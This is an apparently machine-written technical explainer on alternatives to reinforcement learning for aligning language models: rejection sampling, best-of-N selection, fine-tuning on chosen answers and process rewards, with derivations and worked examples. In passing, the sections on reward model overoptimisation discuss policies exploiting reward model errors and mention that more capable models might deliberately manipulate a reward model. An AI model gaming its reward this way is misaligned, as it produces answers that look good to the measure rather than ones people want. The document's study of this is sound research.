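# Rejection sampling, iterative DPO and process reward models as alternatives to reinforcement learning for aligning language models

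## Background: training a language model on rewards

Rejection sampling, iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO) and process reward models are techniques for training a language model to give answers that people, or a checking program, rate highly. In rejection sampling, developers draw many answers from the model, keep the best and train the model on those. In iterative DPO, they pair better and worse answers from the model, train it to favour the better ones, and repeat with fresh pairs. A process reward model grades the individual steps of a solution. All three developed around reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. They replace parts of that technique, which consists of a policy, a source of reward and an objective.

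### The policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer to a prompt x:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats each token as a separate action. One can also treat the complete answer as a single action that earns a single reward. This second view is simpler, and it is enough until individual steps receive their own rewards.

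After pre-training a model on a large amount of text, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts x with good answers y and adjust the model π to minimise −log π(y|x), which makes those answers more probable. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). SFT can teach a model to be accurate or polite if the examples are. But its loss works token by token on supplied answers and includes no examples of what to avoid, whereas a reward applies to whatever the model produces, good or bad.

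### Where the reward comes from

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note. So the usual raw material is comparisons: a labeller sees several answers to one prompt and picks or ranks. Developers then assume that a hidden score r(x,y) lies behind the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

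P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance.

A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. Developers typically take the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Its reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts.

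Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A probabilistic model can handle this noise, but no model that gives each answer a single score can represent preferences that form a cycle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three people each rank three answers consistently, but as a group they prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two votes to one.

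For some tasks, developers can replace the learned score with a verifier, a program that compares a final answer with a known result, or runs code against test cases, and returns right or wrong. A verifier takes little compute and is hard to fool with an answer that only sounds right, but it checks only what its author programmed it to check. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained purely on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers, which the reward did not penalize.

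### The objective and its solution

A learned reward is a stand-in for quality, and a model that pursues it without restraint will find the places where stand-in and quality part. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty. For a prompt x, find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

and both averages run over answers y drawn from π. Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. With a verifier the first reason loses much of its force. The formula stays the same, and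 *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states it for learned and programmed rewards alike.

The problem has an exact solution. Define

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

and the sum runs over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put that in place of r in the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel, leaving

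β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π∗)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π∗ itself. (One can also get there with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, as in *Learning When to Think* (2026): setting the derivative to zero gives r − β(log π − log π_ref + 1) + λ = 0, and solving for π gives the same exponential.)

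Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. As an example, which we will also use for the other methods, suppose a prompt has only four possible answers.

| | Reward | Reference model | Solution, β = 5 | Solution, β = 1 | Solution, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.321 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
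| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.294 | 0.173 | 0.041 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.239 | 0.314 | 0.203 |
| D | 3 | 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.427 | 0.749 |
| Expected reward | | 1.00 | 1.21 | 2.08 | 2.69 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1.40 |

At β = 1, the reference model scores 1.00 on the objective, because its average reward is 1.00 and its KL penalty is zero. The solution has an average reward of 2.08 and a KL penalty of 0.54, so it scores about 1.55, which equals log Z. A policy that always answers D gets the top reward of 3, but its KL penalty is log 10 ≈ 2.30, so it scores only 0.70, less than the untrained reference model. The objective therefore favours shifting probability towards better answers, by an amount that depends on β.

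Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the solution, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. It also cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, which is all the objective needs. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so every correct answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β). If D were the only correct answer of the four, β = 1 would raise its probability from 0.10 to only 0.23, while β = 0.1 would raise it above 0.999.

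This calculation is easy with four answers, but a real model has too many possible answers to list. Zeng and colleagues give Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. One can estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference model, but one still has to train a network on samples to generate answers in the proportions of π∗. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats PPO, the classic reinforcement-learning algorithm for this task, as one way to approximate the optimum, and DPO as a different method that starts from the closed-form solution.

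### PPO and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods sample an answer from the current policy, score it, and move the model's parameters in the direction of reward × ∇ log π(y|x). This makes high-reward answers more probable, but the updates are noisy. If all rewards are positive, every sampled answer's probability is pushed up, and better answers are only pushed harder. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected reward, reduces this noise. The difference is called the advantage, and it is positive for answers that are better than expected and negative for those that are worse.

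Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. This prediction is hard to learn because, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, the reward model usually scores only the last token.

PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability now and its probability under the policy that generated the sample, and it maximises

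min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage. With ε = 0.2, say, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets no further push down once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. Clipping holds the policy near the version that produced the current batch; the KL penalty, which PPO subtracts from the reward token by token, holds it near the reference model over the whole of training.

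Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, throws out the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and uses the group itself as the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of answer i receives the same Aᵢ, clipping works as before, and the KL penalty goes directly into the loss. Suppose a group of four draws from the example is A, A, B, C. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 2, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. B is a mediocre answer but gets a positive advantage because the group's average reward is low. D, the best answer, gets no credit because it was not drawn, which happens in about two in three groups of four. Larger groups help, and DeepSeekMath samples 64 answers per question.

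A verifier gives each answer a reward of one or zero, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and, apart from the KL term, that prompt contributes nothing to the model's training.

### Why developers looked for something else

PPO with a learned reward uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO removes the critic but still needs a reward model unless a verifier supplies the reward, although Zeng and colleagues write that GRPO does not require a reward model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model during training, because its loss directly uses the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer.

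Training on rewards can also be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the term β log Z(x), which acts as the ideal baseline. In the four-answer example at β = 1, this term is 1.55. Answers with rewards below it (A and B) should lose probability, and those with rewards above it (C and D) should gain. Omitting the term doesn't change the optimum but can make the gradient very noisy, and the critic used in its place is itself difficult to train. Reward model training can also be unstable, which is partly why the InstructGPT team chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

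The complaint about tuning has the least hard evidence behind it. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model for dialogue and could find no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned base model they used for comparison. This illustrates how PPO fared in practice in 2023, but one badly trained model doesn't show that the algorithm is at fault. The complaint that reinforcement learning is too complicated is also partly about PPO specifically. Zeng and colleagues relay the argument that gradients in language-model fine-tuning are not noisy enough to justify PPO's cautious updates, and that REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, is sufficient, with the average reward of the other samples as the baseline.

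Rejection sampling and iterative DPO still generate many answers from the model during training and still need something to score them, but they simplify the steps after scoring.

### How to update, and what to judge

*DeepSeekMath* compares the methods by writing each one's gradient as an average of ∇ log π over a set of answers, with each answer's term multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is 1. For fine-tuning on the model's own verified answers, it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For DPO it is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. For GRPO it is the advantage. The methods differ in this coefficient and in which version of the model produced the answers.

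What the reward judges is a separate choice. An outcome reward judges the answer as a whole, often only its final result. A process reward judges each step of the reasoning, and a process reward model (PRM) is a network which developers train to give such judgements, scoring each step in the light of the steps before it. Since a PRM only produces scores, it does not compete with rejection sampling, DPO or PPO. Any of them can use it:

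| Update method | With an outcome reward | With a process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | Keep the answers with a correct final result | Keep the answers whose steps score well |
| Preference loss (DPO) | Pair a better answer with a worse one | Pair a better step with a worse one from the same point |
| Policy gradient (PPO, GRPO) | Give the whole answer one reward | Give each step its own reward |

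The DeepSeekMath team ran GRPO with outcome rewards and, separately, with process rewards. With outcome rewards, every token in an answer had the same advantage. With process rewards, the team standardised the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage was the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later steps. The clipped objective was the same in both cases.

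## Best-of-N sampling: what choosing the highest-scoring answer does

Best-of-N sampling needs no training. For each prompt, a developer draws N answers from a model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. The developer usually scores each answer as a whole, but can also combine scores for its individual steps. Papers on language models often call the procedure rejection sampling.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged but produces answers with different probabilities from the base model's. It therefore defines a policy, which one can compare with the solution of the KL-penalised objective, using the base model as the reference.

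### The distribution of the winner

Suppose that no two answers have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. The procedure returns y when the first event happens and the second doesn't, so

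π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for any model with a finite number of possible answers. In the four-answer example, F is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for A, B, C and D. With N = 4, the fourth powers are 0.026, 0.240, 0.656 and 1. A's new probability is 0.026, and each other answer's new probability is its fourth-power value minus the previous answer's.

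| | Reward | Base model | Best of 4 | Optimal solution, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.400 | 0.026 | 0.085 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.416 | 0.314 |
| D | 3 | 0.100 | 0.344 | 0.427 |
| Expected reward | | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| KL from base model | | 0 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Best-of-4 and the optimal policy have the same expected reward to two decimal places, but best-of-4 has a slightly higher KL divergence. With β = 1, best-of-4 scores 1.49 on the objective, compared with 1.55 for the optimum.

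They reach that reward with different probabilities. Best-of-4 almost eliminates A but gives D less probability than the optimal solution does, because it uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, the best-of-4 column would not change, while the optimal solution would put nearly all its probability on D. Best-of-N also can't multiply any answer's probability by more than N, since an answer is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in one.

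Rejection sampling, in the statistician's sense, can sample from the optimal solution exactly. It draws an answer, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. In the example with β = 1, this takes 4.3 draws on average, about as many as best-of-4. But Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the number of draws can grow as exp(r_max/β). With rewards from 0 to 10 and β = 0.5, that is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Best-of-N always draws N answers and doesn't require knowing the highest possible reward.

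### Win rate and KL

Two formulas describe how far best-of-N moves a model, and both follow from looking at ranks instead of rewards. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. If rewards vary continuously, so that ties never happen, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for answers from the base model. The largest of N uniform draws has density N u^(N−1). An answer at rank u beats a fresh answer from the base model with probability u, so the win rate of best-of-N against the base model is

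∫ u · N u^(N−1) du = N/(N + 1)

and the KL divergence is

∫ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

Neither depends on the prompt, the model or the reward. The first holds because, if we draw N + 1 answers and give one to the opponent, the best answer is among the other N with probability N/(N + 1).

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive both formulas by assuming that rewards are continuous. They argue that this assumption introduces little error because a language model has so many possible answers, though it is strictly false, since the answers are discrete and each has some positive probability. Many earlier papers treated the KL formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, as is N/(N + 1) for the win rate (with ties counting as half a win). The four-answer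 example shows how gaps develop between these bounds and the true values.

| N | Expected reward | True KL | log N − (N − 1)/N | True win rate | N/(N + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.81 | 1.68 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

By N = 64 the procedure returns D almost every time. The true KL can't exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30, the KL of always answering D, but the value given by the formula keeps growing with log N. The win rate stops at 0.95 because the base model also answers D one time in ten, and those ties count as half a win.

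Beirami and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1. The true KL never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, however many samples one draws. The formula is accurate while the N draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, but it fails once N is large enough that the highest-scoring answer turns up repeatedly. If no answer has probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ.

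The formula therefore suits long, open-ended answers but works poorly for short factual ones. When the researchers tried Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at N ≈ 20. They propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability of the winning answer. It followed the exact value closely in most of their tests, but its variance can be high when a rare answer may or may not turn up.

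Ties are normal with a verifier, because correct answers all get the same score. If the base model is right with probability p and the procedure picks at random among the correct answers, the KL divergence from the base model can't exceed log(1/p). For a prompt that the model gets right half the time, that limit is about 0.69 nats, however large N is.

The error in the formula has mostly made best-of-N look worse than it is. Researchers who use the formula to plot reward against KL overstate the KL of best-of-N and place it too far to the right.

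### How close it comes to the optimum

Best-of-N has often matched or beaten reinforcement learning in plots of reward against KL, even though it uses no optimiser. Two theoretical results partly explain why.

Gui and colleagues treat best-of-N as one member of a family of policies that multiply the base model's probabilities by an increasing function of the reward. The function is exp(r/β) for the KL-penalised objective and N u^(N−1) for best-of-N, where u is the rank defined above. They then find the member with the highest win rate at a given KL. Since the win rate is the average of u, this is the KL-penalised objective with u in place of the reward, and the optimal function is exp(cu), with c set by the allowed KL. With continuous rewards, best-of-N's win rate is never more than 1 percentage point below this optimum. The gap is widest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and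 the optimal policy with the same KL wins about 67.6%.

The result depends on using win rate as the measure of quality. Gui and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that comparisons reveal only which answer is better, so any increasing transformation of the reward would fit them equally well. But if the Bradley-Terry model is right, comparisons reveal more than that, because how often people prefer one answer to another depends on the size of the difference in reward. When that size matters, as when one answer in a thousand is vastly better than the rest, a policy based only on ranks will undervalue that answer.

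*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, as answers get longer, best-of-N with N = exp(Δ) approaches the policy with the highest expected reward within a KL budget of Δ. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token scores. No real language model works like this, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A more general step in the proof shows that any policy within the budget whose expected reward is ε below the optimum has a KL divergence of at most αε nats from the optimal policy, where α corresponds to 1/β. In the four-answer example, the optimal policy with the same KL as best-of-4 has an expected reward of 2.13, about 0.06 higher than best-of-4, and the KL between the two policies is also about 0.06 nats.

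A near-optimal trade-off between win rate and KL doesn't imply identical behaviour, though. Beirami and colleagues compute both families for a model with three possible answers, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The curves of win rate against KL almost coincide, but the distributions can differ a good deal.

Gui and colleagues also see an advantage in best-of-N having no explicit KL penalty. Training with a penalty requires estimating the KL from a limited number of samples, and the optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-N needs no such estimate, because N alone determines how far the policy can move. KL may also be a poor measure of what people want to preserve. In their experiments, models with similar estimated KL differed widely in answer length.

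### What it costs and what it can't reach

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers for every one it returns. Since KL divergence from the base model grows only with log N, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers. Best-of-1,000 is at most 5.9 nats from the base model, and best-of-60,000 about 10. A developer who serves many users will rarely generate this many answers for every request, which is the main reason for training a model to imitate the best-of-N policy instead.

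Selection also can't return an answer that the base model never produces, and in practice it can't return one that the model almost never produces. If each draw is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 draws at p = 0.01 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001. Reinforcement learning starts from the same base model and has the same trouble finding rare successes at first. Once it finds one, though, it can make such answers more common in the next round of sampling, whereas best-of-N keeps drawing from the same distribution.

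Best-of-N always draws N answers, even when an early one is good. The alternative that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat draws until an answer reaches a reward threshold. With continuous rewards and a threshold that one answer in four meets, it needs four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. It also moves further from the original model, with a KL of log 4 ≈ 1.39 compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. So rewind-and-repeat gets more reward than best-of-N from the same amount of computing, but less from the same KL.

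### When the reward model is wrong

A learned reward model makes mistakes, which the discussion so far has ignored, and picking the highest-scoring of many answers makes it more likely that best-of-N returns one the model overrates. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is of a kind that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. The model would still look excellent on any ordinary test set because such answers are so rare, but best-of-N would return one about 0.1% of the time with 10 samples, 10% with 1,000, and 63% with 10,000.

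Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive for the purpose, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

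The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and coefficients a and b fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The researchers chose the first form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then checked it with an experiment up to N = 60,000. It held. (The second can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

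On the best-of-N curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. KL grows so slowly with N that if the peak were at N = 100, the whole gain would be gone only at around five million samples. Overshooting the best N by a factor of two or three lowers the gold score only slightly under this law.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients through two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the milder version, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selection then favors noise as well as reward, so the true gain is a fixed share of the apparent gain, or half if the noise and the reward have equal variance. This effect, which they connect with a, can slow progress but can't reverse it. They attribute the decline to answers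 unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They connect this with b, which shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because it counts every change in the policy, including the many changes during training that have nothing to do with the reward. In their experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and it also needed more KL to over-optimise. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. In their setup, a KL penalty did not improve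 the gold score at a given KL and acted like stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

The experiment does not measure errors that the gold model shares with the proxies, which belong to the same model family, or the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The policies were also weak by today's standards. The paper says they were probably not capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and it advises caution about extending the curves to systems that are.

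### How large N should be

Huang and colleagues replace the fitted curve with a guarantee. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the base model, and let C measure how far the base model is from covering good answers (the average, over a good policy's answers, of that policy's probability divided by the base model's). Leaving out constants and logarithms, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-N against the good policy is at most

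C/N + √(N ε²)

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good answer, which falls as N grows. The second is the risk of choosing an answer that the reward model overrates. It rises with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was, which gives the reward model's error on that answer up to N times as much weight. The sum is smallest when N is around (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's typical error ε raises the best N by about 60%.

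They also construct cases in which the second term does grow this way, so the danger is not an artefact of a loose bound. Even with the ideal N, the shortfall is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), while the smallest shortfall any method could achieve is of order √(Cε²). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, these expressions are 0.10 and about 0.03.

On this account, N must be large to find good answers but small to stay near answers that the reward model can judge. The proposed alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these two requirements. It draws many answers and accepts each with a probability that grows linearly with its reward above a cut-off. A second parameter, set independently of N, controls how strongly it favours high-reward answers. The method's guarantee does not deteriorate as N grows.

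In the experiments, the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers ran best-of-8,192 with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, accuracy was 5.6% below the base model's, while the pessimistic method roughly matched the base model. With the strongest, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because the researchers tuned its extra parameter but kept N at 8,192.

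The theory predicts these mixed results. When an answer is either right or wrong, C is at least the largest ratio of the good policy's probabilities to the base model's. Under that stricter kind of coverage, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to the best possible. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N still fails much faster than Gao and colleagues' law would suggest for a typical case. Under their curve, a policy that has lost its entire gain by N = 8,192 must have peaked before N ≈ 20.

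A preprint from September 2026 asks how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M has a short explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, nothing is known about the others, and the best of 2M normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by just 37%.

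They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. With the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The results were nearly the same when they replaced best-of-N with the exponential weighting that reinforcement learning is meant to produce, which suggests that the reward model limits the peak gold score and the optimisation method has little effect on it. However, they approximated that weighting by reweighting the same answers, without training a policy.

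Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), which for best-of-N means that N may grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. Huang and colleagues are much more cautious. In their analysis, if the reward model's squared error falls as 1/M, a common rate in statistics, the best N grows only as the cube root of M. The results differ because of their assumptions. Huang and colleagues guard against the worst reward function that fits a given average error. Aouad and colleagues' 2026 theorem assumes rewards have no structure that a reward model could get systematically wrong, and it reaches its ceiling with an ideal proxy, for which extra optimisation neither helps nor harms. Neither analysis gives the right N for a particular reward model, since the constants are unknown and the best N may differ from prompt to prompt. Finding it requires a measure of quality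 other than the reward model, such as fresh human comparisons on the selected answers at several values of N.

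## Fine-tuning on the chosen answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) does the repeated sampling of best-of-N during training instead of each time the model is used. The developer samples N answers to each training prompt, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them, so that a single answer is more likely to be good. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes the technique as among the most widely used and least documented in preference fine-tuning, with no canonical implementation.

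### One round

In each round, the developer takes a batch of prompts, samples N answers to each, and scores them all with a reward model or a verifier. The sampling temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, is set high enough to make the answers differ.

The developer next chooses which answers to keep. These can be the best answer to each prompt, every answer that a verifier accepts, or the top-scoring fraction of the whole batch regardless of prompt. If the four draws in the running example are A, A, B and C, keeping the best answer means keeping C, while a verifier that accepts only D leaves nothing to train on. A cut-off across the whole batch is risky with a learned reward, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards may determine which prompts' answers pass. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, give this as one reason to treat each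 prompt separately.

The developer may then remove duplicates. If a verifier accepts both C and D, the kept answers contain about two Cs for every D, and a model that fits them perfectly preserves that ratio. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each, so the model learns to give them equally often, which protects the rarer solution. Long solutions seldom match word for word, so the developer needs a looser test for them, such as whether two solutions perform the same calculations.

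The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers. Sampling, scoring and training are separate jobs, so the developer can load one model at a time instead of the four that PPO loads together, as Dong and colleagues point out.

### Versions of the loop

The published versions differ in what they sample, what they keep and which copy of the model they train next.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) generates one solution per problem by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and fine-tunes the model on the solutions whose final answer is correct. In each round, the newest model writes the solutions, but fine-tuning restarts from the original pre-trained model to avoid overfitting. With STaR, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 72.5% on the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA. This was 12.5 points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned to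 answer directly, and about level with a fine-tuned model 30 times larger (73.0%).

RAFT samples several answers per prompt, fine-tunes the newest model on the one that a reward model scores highest, and repeats until the reward stops rising. The developer can also subtract β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each reward before ranking, so that an answer whose probability has already grown a lot since the start of training needs a higher reward to be chosen.

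ReST alternates between a "Grow" step, in which the current model generates a large dataset, and an "Improve" step, in which it trains on the part that passes a filter. One dataset can be used for several Improve steps, according to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024). This reduces sampling, but the later steps train on answers from an earlier version of the model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies the scheme to ReST-EM, which has one generation step and one training step per round. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) places RFT (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) in the same family, since it samples n answers per prompt, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest.

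The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical algorithm for problems in which some of the variables are hidden. Here the developer knows the correct result but not the reasoning that leads to it. The expectation step samples reasoning that reaches the result, and the maximisation step makes that reasoning more probable.

### RFT as a policy gradient

Let r(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts answer y and 0 otherwise, and let p be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. Then p is the sum of π(y|x) r(y) over all answers. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is

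∇p = E[r(y) ∇log π(y|x)]

To estimate this from n samples, we average r(yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ|x). Wrong answers contribute zero, which leaves the sum of ∇log π over the correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers moves the model in the same direction. The first gradient step of RFT on fresh samples is therefore a step of REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. Zelikman and colleagues use this derivation to present STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

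Wrong answers still lose probability on average, because probabilities sum to one and correct answers gain. Subtracting p as a baseline would give correct answers a weight of 1 − p and wrong ones −p without changing the expected gradient. RFT doesn't directly lower the probability of the particular wrong answers it samples, so its gradient is usually noisier.

The same argument applies when a reward model selects the answers. The average of ∇log π over best-of-N winners equals the average of (π_N/π) ∇log π over ordinary samples, so the first fine-tuning step is a policy gradient step with the ratio π_N/π as the reward. For N = 4 in the running example, the ratios for A, B, C and D are 0.06, 0.72, 2.08 and 3.44. Their average under the original model is 1, and subtracting it gives advantages of −0.94, −0.29, 1.08 and 2.44.

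After the first step the two methods diverge, because the samples now come from an older policy. A policy gradient would correct for this by weighting each answer by π/π_old, but supervised fine-tuning does not. Over many passes through the same data, the model approaches the distribution of the kept answers, which is the old policy restricted to correct ones. By contrast, any policy that always answers correctly maximises expected reward. Yao and colleagues use a variant, RAFT++, that restores the ratio for each token and clips it as PPO does, treating every kept answer as having an advantage of 1. STaR adds another bias because its greedy answers are not random samples from the policy.

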